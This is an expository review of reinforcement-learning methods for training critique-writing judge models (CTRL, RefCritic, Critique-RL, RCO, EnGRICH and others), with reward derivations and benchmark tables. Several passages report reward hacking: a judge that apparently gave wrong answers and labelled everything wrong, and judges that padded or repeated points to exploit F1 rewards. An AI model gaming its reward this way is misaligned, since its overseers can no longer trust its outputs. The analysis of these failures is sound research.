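When a task has an answer key, developers can use reinforcement learning to reward a judge for critiques that lead to right answers. Another model writes the corrections, and the judge never trains on their text.

In each round of training, a model answers a question and the judge writes a critique with a verdict and advice. The reviser, usually the model that gave the original answer, then rewrites that answer. A program checks the new answer against the key, or runs tests on it if it is code. The result becomes the judge's reward, and only the judge's weights change.

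Suppose the judge writes eight critiques of the bakery answer, and only two of them lead the reviser to the right answer, 50 rolls. The average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each critique's reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The two successful critiques get +1.73 and become more likely, while the other six get −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight critiques had succeeded, or none had, each would get zero and the judge would learn nothing from this answer.

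Developers also have to be careful about where the answers come from. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, let a judge write the answers it would later judge, but rewarded it only for accurate verdicts. The model seems to have learned to earn this reward by giving wrong answers and then labeling everything wrong. Training on a fixed set of answers worked much better.

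### CTRL: a reward for the revision alone

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe CTRL, a method for training judges of code. The judge receives a reward of 1 if the program revised using its advice passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, so it gets no direct reward for its verdict. The judge started as a copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and another copy, which stayed fixed, wrote and revised the programs.

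The researchers trained the judge first with supervised learning, then with reinforcement learning. For the supervised stage, they ran each program and gave a model the result as a hint, for example an input on which the program failed. The model used the hint to write a critique. The researchers then left the hint out of the training input, much as SCRIT leaves out its reference solutions.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. The two middle columns are shares of all programs, not repair and spoiling rates.

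| Judge | Right after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Verdicts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no revision) | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.2 |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.1 |

Imitation made the judge's verdicts much better but did not improve the revised programs. Reinforcement learning added 3.4 points to the revised programs and only half a point to the verdicts. Almost two thirds of those 3.4 points came from breaking fewer programs that were already right. The judge's critiques led the reviser to break 38% of these programs after imitation, but only 11% after reinforcement learning. The share of wrong programs that the reviser repaired rose from 3.8% to 5.1%.

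The reviser got a second attempt with every judge in the table, so the second attempt alone can't explain the differences between the judges. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a study of AI agents, tested the effect of critiques more directly by comparing revision after a critique with a fresh attempt on the same computing budget. The critiques gave larger gains throughout training. In a fresh attempt, though, the model doesn't work from its earlier attempt, as it would in direct refinement.

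CTRL's critiques led to bigger rewrites than the untrained model's critiques did. On a scale where 1 means identical code, the average similarity between original and revised programs was 0.31 with CTRL's critiques and 0.48 with the untrained model's. The revised programs were also slower. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

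One of the sample critiques suggests a reason. The task was to count the substrings with at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones, and the program double-counted those that met both conditions. The critique mentions an overlap but also wrongly states that the program skips some substrings. It then recommends checking every substring with nested loops. A reviser that follows this advice could get the right count with slow code, and the judge would earn the full reward even though its diagnosis was partly false. The instructions told the judge not to provide direct solutions, but a full description of how to write a different program comes close to one.

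### Accurate verdicts, unhelpful advice

*RefCritic* also began with imitation, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques from a larger reasoning model and keeping only critiques with correct verdicts. On answers to AIME25, the 2025 edition of a difficult American mathematics contest, verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Accuracy before any revision was 14.4%. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, imitation raised verdict accuracy from 71.5% to 78.9% but lowered accuracy after revision from 52.1% to 51.4%.

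The researchers found that the judges often reached correct verdicts by flawed reasoning. Their advice tended to be vague or to restate the problem. The weaker model's 80.6% is also unimpressive because only about 14% of its answers were right. If the test used the same mix, a judge that rejected every answer would have scored about 86%. This doesn't apply to the stronger model, which got about half of its answers right.

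To make the advice more useful, the researchers used a two-part reward in reinforcement learning:

reward = *v* + λ*r*.

Here *v* is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and *r* is the share of revisions that are right. The second part counts only if the answer was wrong and the judge flagged it. The weight λ sets how much the revisions matter.

| Original answer | Judge's verdict | Reward |
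|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 + λ*r* |

The reviser rewrites the answer eight times for each critique. If the judge catches a wrong answer, three of the eight revisions are right, and λ is 1, then the reward is 1 + 3/8 = 1.375.

The condition on *r* matters because a reviser can leave a right answer right even after the judge wrongly flags it. Yang and colleagues tried a revision reward without this condition. Their judge gets 0.8 for approving a right answer that stays right and 0.7 for flagging it if the revised answer is right, so a harmless false alarm reduces the reward by only 0.1. Adding this reward still improved verdict accuracy in their tests, perhaps because it also favored better reasoning.

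### How the bonus shifts the verdict

The two-part reward gives more for catching a wrong answer than for approving a right one, which should make a judge flag answers that it rates as slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The calculation below is ours.

Suppose the judge thinks that an answer is wrong with probability *p*, and that a share *s* of the revisions will be right if the answer is indeed wrong. Flagging the answer earns *p*(1 + λ*s*) on average. Approving it earns 1 − *p*. Flagging is better when

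*p*(1 + λ*s*) > 1 − *p*,

which is the same as

*p* > 1/(2 + λ*s*).

In the example above, λ is 1 and *s* is 3/8, so a judge that maximizes its reward flags an answer once the probability that it is wrong exceeds 1/2.375, or 42%. Without the bonus, the threshold would be 50%. With λ at 1, the threshold ranges from 33%, when every revision succeeds, to 50%, on problems the reviser can never fix.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the direction of this effect. They gave a judge 0.8 for catching a wrong answer and 0.6 for approving a right one, so the judge should reject an answer when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 0.6/1.4, or 43%. This judge approved fewer of the right answers than a judge trained on equal rewards, but the answers it approved were more often right. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

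Whether 42% is a good threshold depends on how often the reviser spoils right answers. Let *q* be the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Flagging then repairs an answer with probability *ps* and spoils one with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, so it raises the expected number of right answers only when

*p* > *q*/(*q* + *s*).

If *q* is 25% and *s* is 3/8, this threshold is 40%, close to the judge's. If the reviser spoils only 5% of right answers, the judge should flag every answer with more than a 12% chance of being wrong. The two-part reward doesn't depend on *q*, so it can't adjust the judge to how often the reviser spoils right answers.

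### Separating the revision reward from extra training

Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, since eight critiques per answer and eight revisions per critique make 64 revisions of every answer. The *RefCritic* researchers therefore trained with λ at 0 for 600 steps, which requires no revisions, and then with λ at 1 for another 300. As a control, they also trained the weaker model for the same number of steps with λ at 0 throughout. The table shows accuracy after revision on two years of the contest and on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems.

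| Training of the judge | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, no revision | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward, first phase | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then verdict reward again | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or then verdict and revision rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where the revision reward adds 1.6, 1.3 and 2.1 points. Without the control, the reward would have appeared to add 2.7, 3.9 and 4.3 points over the first phase, but extra training accounts for 41% to 67% of those gains.

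All three results are gains, which is encouraging. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 1.6 points is about half a problem. The researchers also did not repeat the control with the stronger model.

Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts, and not for useful advice, helped more than the revision reward did. On AIME25, it raised accuracy after revision from 15.0% to 19.6%. One reason may be that the reviser works only on flagged answers, so with better verdicts it receives more of the answers that need fixing. Another may be that this judge reasoned at greater length, which left more room to find the actual error. Its average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens over all of reinforcement learning.

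The importance of verdicts also makes the revision reward's gain harder to interpret. It could come from better advice, or from a lower threshold for revision, which sends more wrong answers to the reviser. The ablation doesn't report verdict accuracy, which would have helped distinguish the two.

The researchers also tested the verdicts without the advice. They sampled many answers to each question, removed those the judge rejected, and took a majority vote among the rest. The final phase of training raised voting accuracy by 0.7 to 2.8 points for the weaker model, while the change for the stronger one ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 1.0. But these tests compared a judge trained for 900 steps with one trained for 600, and included no judge with 900 steps of verdict training. The extra steps might therefore explain the gains, and the revision reward may not have improved the verdicts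 at all.

### Too cautious or too aggressive

Xi and colleagues looked at what happens when the reward depends only on revisions. They trained a small judge, based on Qwen2.5-3B, on grade-school mathematics with three different rewards:

| What happens to the answer | Reward for a right revision | Reward for improvement | Reward for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
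| Right becomes wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong becomes right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CTRL uses the reward for a right revision. With either this reward or the reward for improvement, the judge became too cautious. It led the reviser to spoil fewer right answers but hardly increased the number of wrong ones repaired. With the reward for correction, the judge became too aggressive, leading the reviser to repair more wrong answers but keep spoiling right ones. In all three cases, the judge got better at recognizing either right or wrong answers and worse at recognizing the other kind.

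It makes sense that the first two rewards had similar effects. The original answer is right or wrong before the judge writes anything, so for any one answer, the reward for improvement equals the reward for a right revision minus a constant. If the algorithm compares several critiques of the same answer, the constant cancels out and the two rewards are equivalent.

The threshold calculation helps explain the caution, though this is again our own reasoning and assumes that the reviser leaves approved answers alone. Under both of these rewards, flagging an answer raises the judge's expected reward when *p* exceeds *q*/(*q* + *s*), which is also the threshold that gives the most right answers. If the reviser spoils 25% of flagged right answers and repairs 30% of flagged wrong ones, the threshold is 45%. But early in training the judge's advice is poor. If the reviser repairs only 5% of flagged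 wrong answers, the threshold is 83%, and the judge gets more reward by approving nearly everything. It then gets little practice at giving advice, so the advice may never improve.

The reward for correction takes only 0.2 from the judge for spoiling a right answer but gives it 1 for repairing a wrong one. The threshold becomes 0.2*q*/(0.2*q* + *s*), which is 14% when 30% of the flagged wrong answers get repaired. At that threshold, a judge raises many false alarms.

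Xi and colleagues propose a remedy in two stages, which they call Critique-RL. In the verdict stage, the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and nothing for revisions. In the revision stage, it earns

*r* + β*v*,

where *r* is now 1 if the single revised answer is right, whatever the original was, and *v* is again 1 for a correct verdict. A penalty keeps the judge close to the version that came out of the verdict stage.

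The verdict reward moves the threshold back toward 50%. By the same reasoning as before, the threshold becomes (*q* + β)/(*q* + *s* + 2β). With β at 0.2 and advice that repairs only 5% of the wrong answers, it is 64% instead of 83%. The paper gives β as 0.2 in its description of the training but as 0.9 in an appendix, which would make the threshold 55%.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later adopted the same order of training in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, which trained a model to write, criticize and revise web pages. A program operates each page in a browser and checks every requirement. For the first 15 updates, the judge's reward depends only on its verdicts about the requirements. After that, it depends mainly on how much the revised pages improve.

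Their verdict reward also avoids a weakness of plain accuracy, which is high for a judge that approves everything when most requirements are satisfied. The reward is the accuracy on failed requirements plus the accuracy on satisfied ones, minus 1, so a judge that approves everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that rejects everything also gets 0. With Qwen3.5-9B, the whole system raised the score on the WebRise benchmark by 11.3 points, to 41.5. But one model learned all three abilities together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the judge.

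### Which stage improves the verdicts

Xi and colleagues tested versions of their judge with parts of the training removed. The table shows verdict accuracy and accuracy after revision on the MATH collection and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Each training stage lasts 500 steps.

| Training after imitation | Steps | MATH verdicts | MATH revised | AQuA verdicts | AQuA revised |
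|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.5% | 44.2% | 62.0% | 46.5% |
| Verdict stage only | 500 | 78.7% | 45.9% | 68.2% | 54.7% |
| Revision stage only | 500 | 79.7% | 47.6% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| Both, but without *v* or the penalty in the revision stage | 1,000 | 77.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% | 53.5% |
| Both in full | 1,000 | 82.8% | 48.6% | 69.9% | 56.7% |

The full method scores 82.8% on MATH verdicts, compared with 78.7% without the revision stage. Some or all of this gain could come from extra verdict training, because the full method trains for twice as long and the revision stage also rewards correct verdicts. There is no version with 1,000 steps of verdict training alone, the kind of control that *RefCritic* includes.

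When the revision stage dropped the verdict reward and the penalty, MATH verdicts fell to 77.7%, slightly below their level after the verdict stage, and AQuA verdicts fell by 6.6 points. These judges also had 1,000 steps of training, so the revision reward did not improve verdicts by itself and may have made them worse. However, the researchers also removed the penalty, which could explain some of the decline.

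The two versions trained for 500 steps can be roughly compared. On MATH, the version trained on both rewards scored higher than the one trained on verdicts alone, by 1.0 point for verdicts and 1.7 points after revision. On AQuA, it scored lower, by 1.7 points for verdicts and 0.8 points after revision.

A second round of training also suggests that the judge still had more to learn from verdict rewards. When the researchers repeated both stages, the second verdict stage raised verdict accuracy on MATH from 82.8% to 85.0%, and the second revision stage raised it to 86.5%. If verdict training still helped after 1,000 steps, more of it would probably have helped after the first 500.

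Some of these differences may be noise. When the revision stage used the reward for improvement instead of the reward for a right revision, accuracy after revision was 48.2% on MATH and 53.9% on AQuA, which is 0.4 and 2.8 points lower. If the two rewards are equivalent, as argued above, these losses are due to chance. The loss on AQuA amounts to only seven of its 254 test questions.

The evidence that the full method improves advice is stronger. In another test, the verdicts came from the answer key, so the judges only had to give advice. Accuracy on MATH was 36.9% before revision. It rose to 48.4% with the judge trained by imitation, 50.2% with one trained by CTRL's method and 53.3% with Critique-RL. If no right answers changed, then 18%, 21% and 26% of the wrong answers were corrected. Xi and colleagues infer that learning to give accurate verdicts also helps a judge give useful advice.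 The gains from verdict training in *RefCritic* are consistent with this.

They also had GPT-4o read 600 critiques that had led to successful repairs. It rated 93.3% as high quality, and 96.2% had the correct verdict. So in nearly 4% of the repairs, the judge had apparently approved the wrong answer and the reviser fixed it anyway. The sample contains only successes, so it doesn't show how good the judge's critiques are in general.

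### Results on unfamiliar tasks

CTRL's judge, which had trained only with Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser, could also help a stronger model. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision with the judge's critiques and to 25.5% after five. GPT-4o's own critiques raised it only to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did worse with CTRL's critiques (33.4%) than with its own (34.8%) or those of the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder (35.4%). The judge also chose the better of two answers 64.3% of the time on JudgeBench, which covers general knowledge and reasoning as well as code. Xie and colleagues describe this as competitive with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

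The *RefCritic* judges trained only on mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, revising answers with their critiques raised the weaker model's accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9%, but the model's own critiques, without any training, raised it to 20.9%. The stronger model's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.1%, a gain of 3.1 points, compared with 1.4 points from its own untrained critiques. The final training phase, which used the revision reward, added 1.1 points for the weaker model and 0.5 for the stronger one, again without a control for extra training.

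On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, revision raised accuracy by only 0.5 and 0.6 points. Filtering votes worked better for the stronger model, raising accuracy from 61.6% to 65.1%, but accuracy with filtering was already 64.6% before the revision reward was added.

The judges improved at locating faulty steps, although they had no labels for this task. On ProcessBench, the weaker model's F1 score rose from 49.7 to 68.0 and the stronger model's from 68.8 to 77.1. A separate model extracted the step number from each critique. The researchers did not report scores for judges trained without the revision reward, so the gain may come entirely from verdict training and longer reasoning.

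Critique-RL's judges trained on three sets of mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy after revision on two other sets, SVAMP (simple word problems) and TheoremQA (university-level questions).

| Task and model size | No revision | Imitation | CTRL's method | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, 3 billion | 70.7% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| SVAMP, 7 billion | 80.3% | 83.0% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
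| TheoremQA, 3 billion | 15.1% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 16.8% |
| TheoremQA, 7 billion | 19.4% | 20.5% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

Critique-RL comes first in every row. On TheoremQA, though, its lead over CTRL's method is at most a point.

The judge contributed little to a much larger gain on TheoremQA. When Xi and colleagues used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to answer and revise, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 30.4% with critiques from Critique-RL, and to 29.0% with critiques from the judge trained by CTRL's method. The CTRL judge's verdicts were correct only 21.3% of the time. A judge that approved every answer would have scored 21.6%, so this one was probably approving nearly everything. The reviser still gained more than 7 points, most likely from having a second attempt. That leaves about 1.4 points to attribute to Critique-RL's better verdicts and advice.

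Its verdicts were better, with an accuracy of 51.1%. But 78% of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78%. This one must still have approved many wrong answers. The results were similar on harder contest problems, after training on a broader set of questions. On AIME25, the imitation judge's verdict accuracy was 6.67%, the same as the share of answers that were right, which is what a judge would score if it approved everything. Critique-RL raised this to 30.1%, which means the judge still approved most of the wrong answers. Accuracy after revision was 8.5%, compared with 7.5% for the imitation judge.

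## Rewarding critiques on tasks without an answer key

A program can check whether a revision arrives at 50 rolls, but not whether a revised cover letter is better than the original. For tasks like this, developers usually have another language model, a preference judge, compare the two versions. Its biases then become part of the reward. If it favors long answers, a critique that recommends more examples will produce revisions that win the comparison, while one that recommends cutting a repetitive paragraph may produce better letters that lose it. The judge being trained would learn to recommend more examples. Repeating the comparison averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove the preference for length.

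### Critique utility

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, describe a method called refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO). It collects its training data in five steps:

1. A model answers a prompt.
2. The judge writes four critiques of the answer.
3. The model that wrote the answer revises it five times with each critique.
4. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct compares each revision with the original twice, with the order swapped. The revision gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
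5. The average of the ten results for each critique is its critique utility.

A utility of 0.5 means that the revisions are no better than the original on average. Each answer requires 40 comparisons, and the judge learns only from critiques that it wrote before training. For *N* critiques *c*ᵢ with utilities *U*ᵢ, the loss is

*L* = (1/2*N*) × Σ [log (*p*(*c*ᵢ | *x*) / *p*₀(*c*ᵢ | *x*)) − (*U*ᵢ/β − log *Z*)]²,

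where *Z* is the average of exp(*U*ᵢ/β) over the critiques. Here *x* is the prompt with its answer, *p* is the judge and *p*₀ is the same model before training. The expression *U*ᵢ/β − log *Z* is a target for how much the critique's log-probability should rise or fall. It comes from the formula for the best possible judge when the aim is high utility with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model.

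In an invented example, four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With β set to 0.1, as in the paper, log *Z* is 7.65 and the targets are 1.35, −2.65, −2.65 and −6.65. The first critique should become almost 4 times as likely, the middle two about 14 times less likely, and the last about 770 times less likely. DPO would use only which of two critiques has the higher utility, not the size of the difference.

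Adding the same amount to all four rewards makes no difference, as with GRPO, so a critique gets no credit for an improvement that a second attempt would have brought without the critique.

### Results with different revisers

Yu and colleagues trained five judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. For comparison, they trained the same models with DPO on Qwen's preferences between the critiques themselves. Both methods used about the same number of preference comparisons and updates, so extra training is unlikely to explain differences between them. However, the methods differ in their loss functions as well as their rewards.

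The table shows critique utility in percent for the judge based on Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4 as the preference judge and one revision per critique.

| Reviser | No critique | Untrained judge | Trained on preferences between critiques | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.7 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 82.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.4 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 86.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 72.2 | 78.2 | 67.9 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.2 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 78.4 |
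| Llama-3-70B | 87.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 89.1 |

RCO ranks first with every reviser, but its advantage is smaller when the reviser does well alone. It adds 23.9 points for Llama-2-7B but only 1.6 for Llama-3-70B, the only reviser not used in training. The other four RCO judges add 2.8 to 6.1 points for Llama-3-70B. Llama-3-70B's revisions were worse with the untrained judge's critiques than with no critique. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so critiques from a small judge may add even less for them.

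GPT-4 and Qwen could share a bias toward some style, so the results on questions with an answer key are a useful check. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, accuracy averaged over the five revisers was 42.1% before revision and 54.4% after revision without a critique. It reached 60.8% with the judge trained on preferences between critiques and 71.0% with RCO. This improvement is too large to be a matter of style. On GPQA, RCO's 30.1% was barely above the 29.6% for revision without a critique.

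The five RCO judges' verdicts also improved, by 4.1 to 7.9 points of accuracy on RewardBench, although their verdicts weren't rewarded. In Critique-RL, by contrast, rewarding revisions but not verdicts did not improve verdicts. The difference may be due to RCO's reward, which consists of Qwen's verdicts on answers. A judge that learns which critiques lead to answers Qwen prefers may also learn what Qwen prefers, and Qwen scores 86.1% on RewardBench. The judges trained on preferences between critiques learned from Qwen too, but that training gave them less information about which answers Qwen prefers, and on average their accuracy hardly changed.

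Three doctoral students compared critiques of 200 answers and the revisions that followed. Any two of them agreed on 73.5% to 79.5% of the revisions but only 58.5% to 63% of the critiques, which is a good reason to reward revisions. They preferred RCO's critiques in 38% of cases and those of the judge trained on preferences between critiques in 29.5%. They preferred the revisions that followed RCO's critiques in 47.5% of cases and those that followed the other judge's in 27%. Critiques that seem almost as good to a reader can therefore be much less useful to a reviser. In one case, the other judge recommended citing academic studies, and the reviser made things up.

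### Changing the preference judge

Yu and colleagues also repeated RCO with five other preference judges, including the model being trained. GPT-4 again measured the results.

| Preference judge during training | Accuracy on RewardBench | Critique utility after training |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 90.1% | 83.6 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 89.3% | 81.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 86.1% | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7 |
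| Llama-3-8B, the model being trained | 69.7% | 82.6 |
| PairRM | 54.2% | 77.5 |

(The paper gives 83.9 for Skywork, but its scores on the five tasks average 81.5.)

Above about 70%, the preference judge's accuracy hardly seems to matter. Even PairRM, which does little better than guessing on RewardBench, produced a judge that beat the untrained model's score of 75.8. Averaging over ten comparisons probably helps, since random errors partly cancel out. Comparing an answer with its revision may also be easier than comparing the pairs in RewardBench.

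This is encouraging about random errors but provides little evidence about biases. The judge trained with GPT-4o scored highest, and GPT-4o may well share biases with GPT-4. The 0.4-point lead over Qwen is small, but the table would look much the same if all six preference judges favored the same kind of answer as GPT-4. Checking for this would require grading each version's revisions with human graders or an answer key.

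### Checking whether the reviser followed the critique

A revision can also win for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained judges for creative writing and research reports with three different rewards, all computed by the model gpt-oss-120B:

- The critique-quality reward averages scores on six criteria, such as how specific and actionable the critique is. The model doesn't see the revision.
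- The improvement reward is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the revision is better than the original, equal or worse. The model doesn't see the critique.
- The combined reward, TAIScore, uses everything. The model first rates whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, whether that aspect of the answer improved, and whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the prompt. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward.

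The researchers argue against grading critiques alone because a good critique can be too demanding for its reviser. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to revise a martial-arts story using a critique. When another Qwen3-8B critique recommended adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, the reviser made most of these changes. The larger Qwen3-32B recommended redesigning the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue together. Its critique got a higher quality score, 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser followed only isolated suggestions and scored 3.50 for following the critique, compared with 8.75 for the Qwen3-8B critique.

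Replacing the reviser with a larger model improved the revised answers much more than replacing the judge with one. A larger judge added 0.02 to 0.15 points to the improvement on a ten-point scale, while a larger reviser given the same critiques added 0.31 to 0.56 points.

During training, one copy of Qwen3-8B served as the judge and another as the reviser. The judge wrote four critiques of each answer, the reviser revised the answer once using each critique, and GRPO compared the rewards. The table shows how much a single revision then improved answers on the benchmark WritingBench, where the original answers averaged 72.33.

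| Feedback for the reviser | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | 1.01 |
| Combined-reward judge's critiques of other answers | 0.55 |
| Critiques by untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
| Judge trained on critique quality | 1.90 |
| Judge trained on improvement | 2.11 |
| Judge trained on the combined reward | 2.78 |

The combined reward produced the largest gain, 2.78 points, which was 0.67 more than the improvement reward and 0.88 more than the critique-quality reward. About a third of that gain, 0.97 points, requires no critique. Subtracting it leaves 1.81 points for the combined reward, 1.14 for the improvement reward and 0.93 for the critique-quality reward. Critiques of other answers are a particularly good control because they have the same style and come from the same judge. They helped less than no critique, so the content of the matching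 critiques must matter.

The reason the combined reward won is less clear. The improvement reward has only three values and depends on a single revision, so the four critiques of an answer will often tie. A score from 1 to 10 distinguishes critiques more finely, whether or not it accounts for how closely the reviser followed them. Comparing the combined reward with RCO's critique utility, which averages ten comparisons, would be fairer. The table also lacks results for the untrained Qwen3-8B judge, so we can't tell how much training with any of the three rewards improved it.

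To test for bias in the reward, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions with the same instructions. Excluding ties, the two models agreed on 77.9% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward is far from arbitrary, but the two models could still share a bias.

Kim and colleagues then used DPO to train the answering model to prefer its revisions to its original answers. The trained model did slightly better with critiques from the combined-reward judge than with those from the improvement judge. It scored 75.96 versus 75.63 on WritingBench, and its reports in DeepResearch-Gym, a benchmark for research reports, covered 75.2% versus 74.4% of the reference key points.

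A longer version of the method alternates between training the judge and training the answering model for three rounds, so that the judge can adapt as the answering model improves. This raised the two scores to 76.72 and 76.1%. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the alternating version's answers on 36 prompts and the single-round version's on 5. However, the alternating version also trained the answering model on revisions of its more recent answers, while the single-round version used only revisions of its first ones. The researchers didn't test three rounds with a fixed judge, so the judge's adaptation may have contributed little to the gain.

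There is better evidence that a judge should train with the same model that will later use its critiques. The researchers trained two more judges, one with Qwen3-4B as the reviser and one with Llama-3.2-3B, then used their critiques to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 75.08 and 74.62 on WritingBench, below the 75.41 it reached with critiques from untrained gpt-oss-120B. The small judge therefore lost its advantage over the large untrained one when it trained with a different reviser.

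### Human critiques as a standard

Another way to limit a model's influence on the reward is to have it compare the judge's critique with a human one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* does this for judges that choose between two answers. These judges also often reach the right verdict for bad reasons. On HelpSteer3 items where each model chose the right answer, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were flawed.

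The judge gets a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and 1 + λ if the verdict is right and its critique also matches the human one. To check for a match, GPT-5 mini extracts the decisive arguments from both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which must exceed 0.5. If annotators gave two decisive arguments and the judge gives three, two of which match, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. With only one match, F1 is 0.4 and the judge doesn't get the extra λ.

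Wang and colleagues used 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand to test whether a model needs the human critique to grade accurately. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it had the human critiques for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on any reward that relies on a model grading critiques unaided, including two of the three rewards that Kim and colleagues tested.

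The judge still learned to exploit the reward. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, it listed far too many points. When they used F1 as the reward instead, it eventually kept repeating the same point, so they added a check for repetition.

Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model predicted the reward. The researchers kept updating that model on the pairs with human critiques as the judge changed. The 7-billion-parameter judge's verdict accuracy averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same judge trained on verdicts alone. (The paper prints an average of 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

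This method uses revisions only to test the finished judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, rewrites the answers and could easily fix many errors without reading the critique. It is therefore instructed not to answer the question or change anything the critique doesn't mention. These edit-only revisions are meant to make the result depend on the critique.

| Critiques for the editor | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (code) |
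|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 62.9% | 77.1% |
| Judge trained on verdicts alone | 67.0% | 82.3% |
| Judge trained with human critiques | 68.4% | 87.2% |

The last two rows are the ones to compare, because the judge selected the two best answers before editing, and selection alone improves the results. Training on human critiques added 1.4 points in mathematics and 4.9 in code. The instructions limit the editor's own contribution but don't remove it, because the editor may correct a fact or number that a critique calls wrong. If a critique of the bakery answer said only "40 is wrong", Gemini would be allowed to work out 50 itself.

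### EnGRICH: turning critiques into checklists

A single similarity score discards most of what a human critique contains. In *EnGRICH*, a model learns from human critiques to write a checklist of key points for each pair of answers. A second model then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With *m* points matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, the critique's score is

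*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. A critique with two points matched, one missing and one incorrect scores 4/7, or 0.57. As before, the bonus counts only if the verdict is right.

The checklist has another use when all of the judge's attempts at a pair end in the wrong verdict. Their rewards would all be zero, so the judge tries again with the marked checklist but without the correct verdict. If it now chooses the right answer, the new attempt replaces one of the failed ones.

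Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. They also trained judges with their own version of Wang and colleagues' method on the same data. The table shows average verdict accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Reward for verdicts alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.2% | 67.2% |
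| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH beats training on verdicts alone by 3.3 and 2.9 points. In the same comparison, Wang and colleagues' method makes almost no difference, which weakens the evidence for the 1.9-point gain they reported. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, but the difference between the two results suggests that the effect is fragile.

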